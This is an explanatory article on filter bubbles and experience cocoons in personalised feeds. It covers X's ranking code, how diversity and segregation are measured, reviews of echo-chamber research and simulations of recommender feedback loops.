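# Filter bubbles and personalised experience cocoons: how researchers observe what feed algorithms show people

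## What filter bubbles and experience cocoons are, and how a personalised feed is made

A personalised feed is a list of posts, videos, news stories or products that a company's software selects and orders for one user, using data about that user. Social media apps, video sites, search engines and online shops all use some form of it. Two people who open the same app at the same moment may therefore see different things, and neither can see what the other is shown. The best-known worry about this is the filter bubble, the claim that personalisation by algorithm narrows the information a person encounters without the person choosing it. Researchers still disagree about how far the claim is true, partly because outsiders can rarely observe people's exposure, meaning what a service put on their screens. Engagement, meaning what people clicked, watched, liked or shared, is often easier to count.

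### How a feed is assembled

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company published code for it in 2026. The accompanying documentation describes the process (X, 2026). When a user opens the app, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and from a search across the whole platform. For the search, a model turns the user's history and every post into long lists of numbers, all the same length, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code as it stood in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand candidates. Of these, 50 remain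 after scoring and the app shows 35. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that fail a final check for spam, violence and similar content.

Scoring comes down to predicting engagement. For each candidate, a neural network estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on, about sixty predictions in all. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

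score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. In an example with invented probabilities, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying the link, so A scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. For post B the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.2%, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.21. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If there is also a one-in-2,000 chance that the user would report B, its score drops by 0.117 to 0.093, below A's. The weights apply to one viewer's predicted behaviour, not to running totals, so the popular reading that "one report cancels out 468 likes" is wrong.

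X built the model to score each candidate post independently of the others. Variety depends on the whole list, so the software has to add it after scoring. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. A further step lowers the scores of posts that closely resemble each other. Some parts of the system therefore favour posts that match the user's past behaviour while others counteract this, and the design alone is not enough to determine which has the greater effect on a given person's feed.

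The software adds the user's responses to those 35 posts to the history it uses next time. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report by experts of the Global Partnership on AI, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) explain why this worries people who know how such systems learn. A recommender records responses only to items it picked itself, using its earlier estimate of the user's tastes. If someone watches two sailing videos, more sailing videos appear at the top of the feed, where people tend to click anyway, and the system treats each click as further evidence of a taste for sailing. It gathers no evidence about opera, because it never offered any. Over many rounds, the feed could keep narrowing in a direction the user would not otherwise have taken. Knott and colleagues present this as grounds for an investigation, and their argument does not establish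 whether it happens to real users.

Users also shape their feeds by following, muting and blocking accounts. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of personalisation. In self-selected personalisation, people choose what they receive, as when somebody reads only left-leaning blogs. In pre-selected personalisation, a website, advertiser or other actor does the tailoring, often without the user's deliberate choice or knowledge, as when a news site infers a reader's politics and moves conservative stories up the page. The two can overlap. Someone who uses Facebook's feed because it is curated has chosen pre-selection, while another user may believe that everybody sees the same feed. X's feed combines both kinds, because the user chooses which accounts to follow, while the software adds posts from other accounts and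 sets the order. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart from a record of what appeared on a screen.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

People tended to choose information that fit their beliefs long before personalised feeds existed, a habit communication scholars call selective exposure. During the 1940 US election campaign, researchers found that Democrats and Republicans each came across more of their own party's campaign. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also describe the "pillars" of Dutch society in the first half of the twentieth century, when a Catholic would commonly read a Catholic newspaper, listen to Catholic radio and join a Catholic sports club. Some historians doubt that these divisions were so rigid.

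In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte welcomed the prospect of a "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would compile for a single reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein saw a danger in the same prospect. In 2001 he introduced the term "echo chamber", which has come to mean a setting in which people mostly hear from those who agree with them, with or without an algorithm. In 2006 he wrote of "information cocoons", in which people hear "only what we choose and only what comforts us and pleases us". As that wording suggests, he was mainly concerned with people's own choices.

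The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser placed the responsibility on software instead. Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* opens with two friends, both educated, left-leaning women in the north-eastern United States, who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got investment information and the other got news. Pariser generalised from this to "a unique universe of information for each of us". Bruns (2019) notes in *Filter bubble* that the idea later moved from search engines to social media, where people came to merge it with the echo chamber in everyday speech.

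### The experience cocoon and the loss of public sight

*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, 2018) uses "experience cocoon" for the whole private mix of content, offers and interactions that forms around one person and that nobody else can see. The term is broader than "filter bubble", which usually refers to news and political opinion on one service. A cocoon spans all the services a person uses and includes the advertisements they see and the prices shops quote them, as well as the headlines. It also includes things no algorithm influenced, such as the evening television news, because these are also part of what the person knows.

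Users and software produce the cocoon together. People ignore recommendations, play with them and try to trick them, and their reactions change what they are shown next. Bodo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that users are passive victims. They also doubt that studying one algorithm in isolation can explain the cocoon, because a personalised news site may supply only a small share of a person's news, and a search engine or social network determines who reaches that site.

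Bodo and colleagues are mainly concerned about oversight, and this concern would remain even if every cocoon contained varied material. Newspaper front pages, campaign posters and shop windows used to give people a rough idea of what their neighbours were seeing. Companies such as Nielsen measured audiences, and anyone could find out who owned a paper and how many copies it sold. Bodo and colleagues found nothing comparable for personalised media. Individuals cannot tell whether others share their experience, and society cannot combine millions of private experiences into an overall picture. A regulator who does not know which advertisements or prices people receive cannot notice when something goes wrong or check whether a remedy worked. They call this the "algorithmic control crisis", and compare personalised media with banking, another opaque industry, on which governments eventually imposed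 disclosure duties, stress tests and independent audits.

The Dutch pillars show that sorting news by opinion is old. A Protestant in 1930 may have read only Protestant news, but could buy the Catholic paper at a kiosk. Readers today cannot buy a copy of a neighbour's feed, and Bodo and colleagues add this invisibility to the list of worries. Their account of the past is perhaps a little rosy, since circulation figures never revealed which articles a reader read, but anyone could inspect the articles themselves.

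A platform sees a feed as 35 posts chosen from several thousand candidates. It has a record of what it left out, and it can change the ranking for a random group of users and compare the outcome, but it knows much less about what those users read elsewhere. A user sees the same 35 posts as what was on X that morning, in a day that also included a search engine, two shops and a radio programme, and can't see the rejected candidates. A selection that looks narrow next to the candidate pool may therefore be a small part of a broad media diet, while a feed that looks varied may repeat what the user has already seen elsewhere. This is why researchers disagree about which side to study feeds from. Knott and colleagues concluded that the best methods for studying a recommender's effects exist only inside the companies. Bodo and colleagues lacked that access, so they built a browser plug-in called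 Robin to observe what a sample of the population saw from the user's side.

Published code only partly explains what a feed shows people. Twitter's 2023 release left out key parameters, the model's weights and the data, as the New York University centre CSMaP noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. X published code for its new feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and added the working ranking weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because the role of X's Grok model in the ranking was uncertain. The August weights settle some arguments about how X values a reply against a like, but they cannot show what any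 particular person saw, since that also depends on the person's history and on what others posted that day.

### Is the filter bubble too vague to study?

Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, would prefer to drop the term. Bruns argues that neither Pariser nor Sunstein ever defined their metaphors clearly, so every research team has had to supply its own definition. Studies that disagree about whether filter bubbles exist may therefore have measured different things. Bruns also judged the evidence available in 2019 to be scant, and cited three studies from 2018 in which people with different interests got largely the same search results. To Bruns, the concern about filter bubbles resembles a moral panic. Bruns argues that blaming an algorithm for political polarisation draws attention away from its social causes and lets politicians and journalists avoid asking why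 audiences have left them.

In a later book chapter, also titled *Filter Bubble*, Bruns adds that selective exposure does not imply selective avoidance. People may favour one party's news without avoiding other parties' news, and committed partisans often read the other side closely in order to attack it.

The complaint about definitions is hard to dispute, and Bruns's own definition illustrates the problem. Bruns's 2019 article offers a minimal definition, which doesn't mention algorithms, under which a filter bubble arises when a group of people choose to communicate mainly with each other, for instance in comments. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, use the same term for curation by the platform and "echo chamber" for groups that people form voluntarily. A map of who replies to whom could refute the filter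 bubble in Bruns's sense without testing whether the platform's curation creates one. Some of the reassurance in the 2019 article is also out of date. Bruns argued that most people's feeds stay mixed because their contacts include relatives, colleagues and old friends. A feed that brings in posts from strangers, as X's now does, depends less on that mix of contacts, though this could make it either broader or narrower.

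Researchers can still study a vague term by splitting it into smaller claims that can be tested and rejected separately. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues tried this with a questionnaire for 451 Romanian Facebook users in the spring of 2025. They began with five components but dropped "echo chamber exposure" because the answers to its questions were not consistent with one another. The four they kept were awareness of curation, perceived diversity of sources, ideological sameness, and repeated engagement with the same material. The survey is weak evidence about feeds because its respondents were volunteers, only 6.8% of those who opened the questionnaire finished it, and the answers record what people believe about their feeds, which may differ greatly from what they were shown. But it does show that splitting the idea can reveal a component that does not work.

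For research on exposure, a more useful split is into four questions:

- Difference: do people see different things?
- Narrowing: does each person see less variety than under a stated alternative, such as a feed of followed accounts with the newest post first?
- Cause: is the algorithm responsible, or the user's own choices?
- Consequence: does it change what people think?

Sunstein had already warned about the first two. He worried about narrowing because a person who never meets opposing views may drift towards extremes, and about difference because a society whose members have few experiences in common loses what he called its "social glue".

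How much feeds differ between users is a separate question from how varied each feed is. Imagine two flatmates, Maria and Tom, who use the same video app. Maria gets cooking, cycling, council news, a conservative podcast and a socialist one. Tom gets chess, football, climate science and two talk-show hosts who dislike each other. No video appears on both phones, yet each feed is varied. The reverse also happens. In a US study that Bruns describes in the later chapter, Google News kept referring people to the same five mainstream outlets, so what they saw differed little from user to user and none of them got much variety.

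Suppose Maria's feed narrows to cycling alone. She may have bought a bicycle and unfollowed everyone who posts about anything else, in which case a chronological feed of the accounts she follows would have narrowed too. Or the software may have inferred from three race clips that she wanted only cycling. Her screen would look the same either way, so a record of it can't show why the feed narrowed, or how the feed affects her. Tom could watch only one party's speeches for a month and still vote as he always has, and the partisans in Bruns's account read widely without becoming any more moderate.

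A precise answer to one of the questions may be of little help with the others. In 2013 a group of researchers estimated that 11% of Google searches differed because of personalisation. Three years later, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues could not say whether that figure was high or low, because nobody had established a benchmark.

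## How narrowness is measured

To call a feed narrow, researchers need to measure its variety and compare the result with a baseline. They borrowed most of their measures from information theory, the study of search rankings and research on racial segregation. The same set of feeds can look narrow on one measure and broad on another.

### Variety within one feed

The usual measure of within-user diversity, the variety one person sees, is Shannon entropy. Researchers sort the items in a feed into topics, work out the share p of each topic, and calculate

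H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Shannon entropy, measured in bits, is zero when every item falls under one topic and highest when all topics have equal shares. A 20-item feed with 10 items on politics, 5 on sport, 3 on food and 2 on music has an entropy of 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 1.74 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 3.3 "effective topics", meaning that the feed is as varied as one split evenly over 3.3 topics. A feed split 16/2/1/1 has only 1.02 bits, or about 2.0 effective topics. A simple count would rate the two feeds equal, since both cover four topics. Some researchers still use counts. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted the distinct categories in each run of 50 videos and found that entropy followed a similar trend.

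Entropy also depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. Suppose Tom's feed in January has five items each on sport, news, food and music, with all 20 on different subtopics. By June the five sport items are all about one football club, the five food items are all about bread, and the news and music items have each narrowed to a single subtopic too. The entropy by broad topic is 2 bits in both months, but the entropy by subtopic has fallen from 4.32 bits to 2, or from 20 effective subtopics to 4.

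Whether recommendations appear to narrow can depend on how finely the content is categorised. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers using Amazon product data and calculated entropy, a measure of variety, at several levels of the shop's category tree. After 15 rounds, toy recommendations from one recommender, OneRec, had become less varied across 41 mid-level categories. Across 191 finer categories, entropy stayed at about one and a half times its starting value. The recommendations came to favour fewer parts of the shop while varying more within them, so a study that used only one level would have reported either narrowing or broadening, depending on the level.

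### Overlap between people's feeds

Between-user diversity is a matter of how much different people's feeds have in common. The simplest measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items two feeds share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two 20-item feeds share 12 items, they contain 28 distinct items between them, so their Jaccard index (shared items divided by distinct items) is 12/28, or 0.43. Jaccard scores look lower than most readers would expect, because in this case 60% of each person's feed also appears in the other's.

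Jaccard overlap ignores order, although people are much more likely to see the top of a feed than the bottom. Rank-biased overlap takes this into account. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) sets out the steps. At each depth d, the researcher counts the items that appear in the top d places of both lists and divides by d to get the agreement A_d. A weighted sum then combines the agreements at all depths:

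RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall, so choosing it amounts to guessing how far people scroll. At p = 0.9 the first ten places carry 86% of the weight, and at p = 0.5 the first two carry 88.6%, according to *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013). If two long feeds are identical except that the top two posts are swapped, their agreement is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at every later depth, and the formula reduces to p. The feeds score 0.9 or 0.5 at these two settings, while their Jaccard overlap is 1. Average overlap, a simpler alternative that *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) also defines, gives all depths equal weight and would score two such 20-item feeds at 0.95.

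Yang and colleagues add two measures for the system as a whole. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the recommender shows to at least one person. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally items share the audience:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n² × s̄)

Here sᵢ is the number of people who see item i, n is the number of items and s̄ is the average audience. Four videos with audiences of 10, 5, 3 and 2 have a Gini coefficient of 0.33. If the audiences are 16, 2, 1 and 1, the coefficient rises to 0.58.

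Some researchers combine within-user and between-user diversity in one score, which can hide what has changed. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place every item on a single line of genres. They define between-user diversity as the variance of users' average positions and within-user diversity as the average variance of each user's items. Their "filter bubble effect" is between-user diversity divided by within-user diversity. If one user consumes items at positions 1, 2 and 3, and another at 7, 8 and 9, their averages are 2 and 8, between-user diversity is 9, within-user diversity is 0.67 and the ratio is 13.5. If a recommender then moves the users to 3, 4, 5 and 5, 6, 7, the ratio drops to 1.5, although each user's range is as narrow as before.

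In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommenders that learned from past consumption pulled everyone towards popular items. This greatly reduced the differences between users but barely changed the variety each user consumed. The filter bubble had weakened by their definition. It would have changed little under the definition used in two earlier studies they discuss, which considered only how concentrated each user's consumption was.

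### Segregated audiences and the choice of baseline

Political studies often ask whether left and right use the same sources. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, adapted the isolation index from research on racial segregation. For each outlet, they first calculated the conservative share of its visits, leaving out visitors who placed themselves in the middle. The index is the average of that share over conservatives' visits, minus its average over liberals' visits:

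S = Σ (Cⱼ/C) × (Cⱼ/Vⱼ) − Σ (Lⱼ/L) × (Cⱼ/Vⱼ)

Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the conservative and liberal visits to outlet j, Vⱼ is their sum, and C and L are the totals for all outlets. Suppose outlet X has 80 conservative and 20 liberal readers and outlet Y has the reverse. On average, conservatives visit an outlet whose audience is 68% conservative (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and liberals visit one whose audience is 32% conservative. The index is the difference between these shares, 0.36. It would be 0 if both outlets had the same mix of readers and 1 if the two groups had no outlet in common.

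Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the index to American data from 2006 to 2009. Their results, in percentage points, were:

| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplaces | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| Families | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

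Online news, at 7.5, is more segregated than the evening television news but much less segregated than political talk with friends, so whether switching to it means more or less segregation depends on what it replaced. The comparison with friends is also rougher than it looks in the table, because Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the face-to-face figures from people's reports of how many acquaintances they were fairly sure were strongly liberal or strongly conservative, which leaves out those whose views are mild or unknown.

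The results of later studies also depend on the baseline, the alternative against which researchers measure narrowing. Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, compared web clicks from social media with clicks from search engines and found that people collectively reached a significantly narrower range of sources through social media. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) instead compares American voters' online networks with their neighbourhoods. Both Republicans and Democrats were more isolated from the other party offline than online, so the researchers infer that online environments increase contact between the parties. That holds with the neighbourhood as the baseline, but a different feed might have given the same voters even more contact.

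The best baseline for a claim about algorithms is what the same person would have seen without personalisation, which researchers can estimate in more than one way. A chronological feed of followed accounts removes the ranking but keeps the user's choice of accounts. A random draw from everything on the platform removes both, but almost any real feed will look narrow compared with it.

The unit of counting also affects the result. Gentzkow and Shapiro counted visits, with at most one per person, site and day, so heavy readers had more influence on the index than light ones. Counting by the hour or minute would probably have given a higher index, because people who often visit a site also tend to stay on it longer.

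### How slant scores work and where they mislead

To study what people see, and not only which audiences they belong to, researchers need to place content on a political scale. Many use a slant score based on an outlet's audience. Gentzkow and Shapiro used survey answers from about 12,000 members of a web-tracking panel. They scored the news diet of someone who read only nytimes.com in 2009 as 40% conservative, and that of someone who read only foxnews.com as 88%. A score of 50% did not mark the middle of the population, since 67% of American adults who picked a side called themselves conservative. Flaxman, Goel and Rao also estimated each outlet's conservative share from its audience in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News*.

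An audience-based score describes readers and may reveal little about the content. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, imagine a country where people read only local political news, liberals and conservatives live in different places, and every article is perfectly moderate. The isolation index would be at its maximum even though nobody had read anything slanted. A milder version occurs in practice when a liberal and a conservative outlet print the same news agency report and an audience-based score treats the two copies as different.

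Outlet scores can also hide differences in what people read. The *New York Times* publishes both Paul Krugman, on the left, and Bret Stephens, further right, and a feed can show their columns to different readers. Braghieri and colleagues scored about a million hard-news articles that the 100 most visited American outlets published in 2019. They found that 67% of the variation in slant lay within outlets rather than between them. On Facebook, the gap in average slant between the articles Republicans read and those Democrats read was 50% larger when they scored each article separately than when they gave it its outlet's average. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing reports a similar understatement in a separate set of Facebook data.

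An outlet's centrist average alone cannot show whether both camps share the same stories or each camp shares different ones. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), a study of Twitter, found that left-wing and right-wing users shared many of the same stories from the German alternative news site nachdenkseiten.de.

Gentzkow and Shapiro had anticipated the problem. They looked at two days when one event dominated the news (the Virginia Tech shootings in 2007 and the presidential election in 2008) and found that online segregation was no higher than usual. But they measured only which outlets people chose, so they could not detect liberals and conservatives reading different articles on the same site, which is where Braghieri and colleagues later found much of the difference.

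Scoring a million articles requires a language model, and its labels need checking against human judgement. Braghieri and colleagues had two expert raters and a research assistant place more than 4,400 articles on a scale from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing), then trained the model on the ratings, which raised its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.83. Its scores, averaged by outlet, had a correlation of 0.89 with an established outlet measure, but a model could rank outlets correctly and still misjudge which of their articles lean left. A comparison of individual articles with ratings by the media watchdog Ad Fontes Media is therefore more relevant, and gave a correlation of 0.82. Random errors would exaggerate the variation within outlets, and the 67% estimate allows for them. Systematic errors would be harder to remove. For instance, if the model treated every story about immigration as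 right-wing, a difference in the topics people read would look like a difference in slant.

### Distance from a target

More variety is not always what an editor wants. A newspaper might want its recommendations to reflect the parties' shares of the vote, or to give small groups more room than they usually get. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, proposed measuring how far a list of recommendations departs from a stated target. The expanded version, *RADio* (2024), gives the details. Its preferred measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the feed's distribution Q and the target distribution P:

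D = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

H is the entropy and M is the average of P and Q. The score runs from 0, when the two distributions match, to 1, when they do not overlap.

Which of the two 20-item feeds in the entropy example is further from the target depends on the target chosen. If the target is an equal share for each of the four topics, the feed split 10/5/3/2 scores 0.25 and the feed split 16/2/1/1 scores 0.49, so the second is further away. If the target is instead the reader's own history, and that history is also split 16/2/1/1, the second feed scores 0 and the first scores 0.27, so the first is further away.

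Researchers can also weight each item by 1 divided by its rank, which gives the top item in a list of 20 about 28% of the total weight. Comparing a feed with the same user's history gives a within-user measure. Comparing it with another user's feed gives a between-user measure, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues call fragmentation. They link the targets for such measures to theories of democracy. In a liberal model, where readers decide what is good for them, recommendations should stay close to each reader's interests, and high fragmentation is acceptable. In a participatory model, fragmentation should be low so that citizens have news in common. In a critical model, recommendations should favour viewpoints that are rare in the overall supply.

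Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the measures on MSN News reading data from autumn 2019. Four neural-network recommenders matched readers' past topics more closely than a random selection did, scoring 0.57 to 0.58 against 0.66 (lower is closer). When the researchers used subcategories, such as American football instead of sport, typical scores rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8. Some of their other measures relied on very rough labels. For example, they counted a person in the news as a "minority voice" if that person had no Wikipedia page, a method they called largely oversimplified.

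A divergence score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says what the target is and why. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses these scores, notes that they are not good or bad in themselves. *D-RDW* (2025) prints its target values beside the results so readers can disagree with them. Zhao and colleagues use a related score, Bubble Escape Potential, to compare what an account receives before and after its behaviour changes.

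### How the method predicts the finding

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies of social media. Of these, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The results varied largely with the method. The largest group, 85 studies, used platform data. Most of these mapped who retweets, follows or likes whom and looked for clusters of like-minded people, which they usually found. Most of the 20 surveys asked about people's whole media diet, including newspapers and television, and these tended to find little sign of echo chambers. Terren and Borge's earlier review of 55 studies, which Hartmann and colleagues discuss, found the same split between studies that used platform data and those that relied on what people reported about themselves.

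Studies of platform data and surveys could reach different answers about the same person and both be right. Someone may retweet only one party's politicians and still watch the evening news every day. A cluster of people who retweet one another does not show what else appeared on their screens. Each method is also biased towards its usual finding, which is narrowness for platform data and variety for surveys. Very active partisans are over-represented in platform data, and some studies infer people's politics from their network and then use those politics to explain the network. Survey respondents forget what they saw and tend to overstate how varied it was.

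The total of 76 against 26 does not reliably show whether algorithms narrow feeds. Hartmann and colleagues used "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, so the total includes studies of whom people choose to talk to. They also left "content exposure" and "recommendation algorithms" out of their search terms because these produced more than 10,000 results. This probably excluded many studies that measured feeds without mentioning echo chambers or filter bubbles.

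The 2023 review *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* reported that only two of the studies it covered found no evidence of a filter bubble. Several of those studies propose ways to make recommendations more diverse, and engineers trying to fix a problem have little reason to publish a finding that it does not exist.

Geography and access to data have also shaped the results. In Hartmann and colleagues' review, 54 studies covered the United States. American and British studies found evidence of echo chambers more often than German, French or Dutch ones. Most platform studies used Twitter or Facebook, which once gave researchers easy access to data. Very few covered TikTok or other short-video apps, where the algorithm chooses most of what people see.

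## Theory and simulation: when a feedback loop narrows a feed

A feed that learns from clicks on its own selections could narrow by itself, as Knott and colleagues feared. Researchers can examine that idea without access to any platform by writing down rules for how the feed selects items and how the user responds, then calculating what happens over many rounds.

### A feed with two topics

Suppose a feed has 100 slots, half for topic A and half for topic B. The user clicks 60% of A items and 40% of B items, and these tastes never change. After each round, the software divides the slots in proportion to the clicks each topic received. In the first round A gets 30 clicks and B gets 20, so A's share rises to 30/50, or 60%. In the second, 60 A items get 36 clicks and 40 B items get 16, so A's share rises to 36/52, or 69%. If A's current share is s, its next share is

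s′ = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

The share then rises to 77% and 84%, reaches 98% after ten updates and approaches 100%. The user would still click 40% of B items, but the feed shows hardly any.

Each update multiplies the ratio of A to B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so any lasting difference in click rates eventually gives one topic the whole feed. With click rates of 51% and 49%, A would need about 40 updates to reach 84% of the feed, instead of four. With the original rates of 60% and 40%, the platform gains little from the narrowing, since the overall click rate starts at 50% and can't exceed 60%.

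The result depends on three assumptions. First, the software counts clicks without allowing for how often it showed each topic. If it divided the slots by click rate instead, A's share would go to 60% and stay there. Second, the user never tires of A. If the click rate on A fell by six points for every ten points added to its share, that share would settle at 83%, where the user clicks both topics at the same rate. Third, past clicks decide every slot. If the software always split a fifth of the slots evenly between the topics, A's share would settle near 76%, because clicks alone would give A 83% of the next round and the evenly split slots would lower that to 76%.

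### Interests that change with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) models the user's tastes as changing as well. It uses "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest, and "filter bubble" for the system's limited selection. This differs from the usual meaning of "echo chamber", but the distinction let the team study the user and the software separately.

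The model represents the user's interest in each item as a number. Interests are "strongly degenerate" if they move ever further from their starting values and never return. This happens if each change is limited in size and, at the extremes, interest moves outwards on average by at least some fixed amount. In the simplest version, interest μ changes by kμ + b each time the item appears. If k is positive, interest diverges exponentially from almost any starting point. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of repetition, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears.

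The team then simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user changed the user's interests fastest, so better predictions made the problem worse. Two standard learning algorithms that sometimes try items with uncertain appeal were slower, and random selection was slowest. All except random selection soon concentrated on the five items that clicks reinforced most. A steady supply of new items stopped the user's interests from drifting under random selection and the two learning algorithms, but not under the recommenders with perfect knowledge.

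The definition of degeneracy covers more than narrowing, since a user who became passionate about all 100 items would also meet it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, so it is hard to check which kind of dynamics real people's interests follow.

### Narrower than what?

In the two-topic feed, the software counts clicks produced by its own selection as evidence of taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this problem in communities of 100 simulated users with fixed tastes. Users chose an item in tenth place only if it appealed to them about six times as much as the top item. The baseline was an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true tastes, which would still produce some overlap because people with similar tastes enjoy the same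 things.

When the researchers trained each recommender once, overlap between similar users rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round, overlap rose above the ideal and kept growing, but users didn't enjoy the items correspondingly more. Only random recommendations avoided this. Users who got less out of the system generally overlapped more with their nearest match. This loss of diversity between users is almost the opposite of Pariser's "unique universe" for each person.

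Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, compared recommendations with having no recommender at all. They placed 200 items in a ring, with similar items close together, and let each user try 20. Trying one item tells the user something about its neighbours. Users choose the item with the highest value of

expected enjoyment − ½ × γ × uncertainty

where uncertainty is the variance of the user's estimate and γ measures the user's dislike of risk. Suppose someone watches a film and dislikes it. In the researchers' example, expected enjoyment is then −0.25 for a similar film and −0.125 for a very different one, but the uncertainty is 0.75 for the similar film and 0.94 for the different one. A user with γ above 4/3 picks another film like the one they disliked, because they know what to expect.

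These users narrowed their range of choices even without an algorithm. Recommendations widened each user's range but made users' choices more alike. Neither the narrowing nor the widening occurred when users could learn nothing about an item's neighbours from its value. A narrow range was not necessarily bad for the user. Among users with no recommender and no dislike of risk, those who ranged more widely tended to be less satisfied, because users moved on after disappointments.

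However, the recommender in this model is unusually benign. It has accurate information from the start about how much each item is worth to people in general, and it shares that information with users. It doesn't learn from clicks or try to get more of them, so the finding that recommendations broaden people's choices is only weak evidence about a feed that ranks by predicted engagement.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories to simulate users who sometimes picked from recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves. They varied how often users followed the recommendations. At the end of the simulation, users who followed them more often could appear to have more varied consumption. But at any fixed rate of following them, each person's variety fell over time, with every recommender tested. Barlacchi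 and colleagues call the apparent gain illusory, which seems too strong because the two comparisons measure different things. A person's consumption can be narrower than it was last year and still be broader than it would have been with fewer recommendations. The researchers also found that the rate of following recommendations mainly affected how varied consumption was, not how that variety changed over time, which suggests that recommendations may not be the main cause of the decline.

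Simulations like these show that particular rules lead to narrowing, but researchers need other evidence that a platform and its users follow those rules. To apply the DeepMind result to a video app, for example, a researcher would need to know whether people's interest in a subject grows or fades as the app repeats it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing one of the rules, the model of how users choose, significantly altered the predicted diversity.

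### Adding data from real services

In a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jinghua Piao, Jiazhen Liu and colleagues tried to connect their model of the feedback between people and algorithms to data on 570 million users of news and video services. After a year, the entropy of the content had fallen for more than 57% of active users, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*. The model has three states (diversification, partial cocoons and deep cocoons), with abrupt transitions between them. Matching by similarity pushes users towards a cocoon, and the balance of positive and negative feedback also matters. A research feature from Tsinghua University suggests that users can escape by rejecting some of the algorithm's usual choices and exploring others at random, though the team's leader, Yong Li, doubts that individuals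 can manage this alone.

If each person's variety rose and fell at random, about half of all users would show a fall after a year, so the 57% is not far above what chance would produce. The figure also comes from comparing people with themselves a year earlier, so it can't separate the algorithm's effect from the kind of narrowing that Aridor and colleagues found in users with no recommender.

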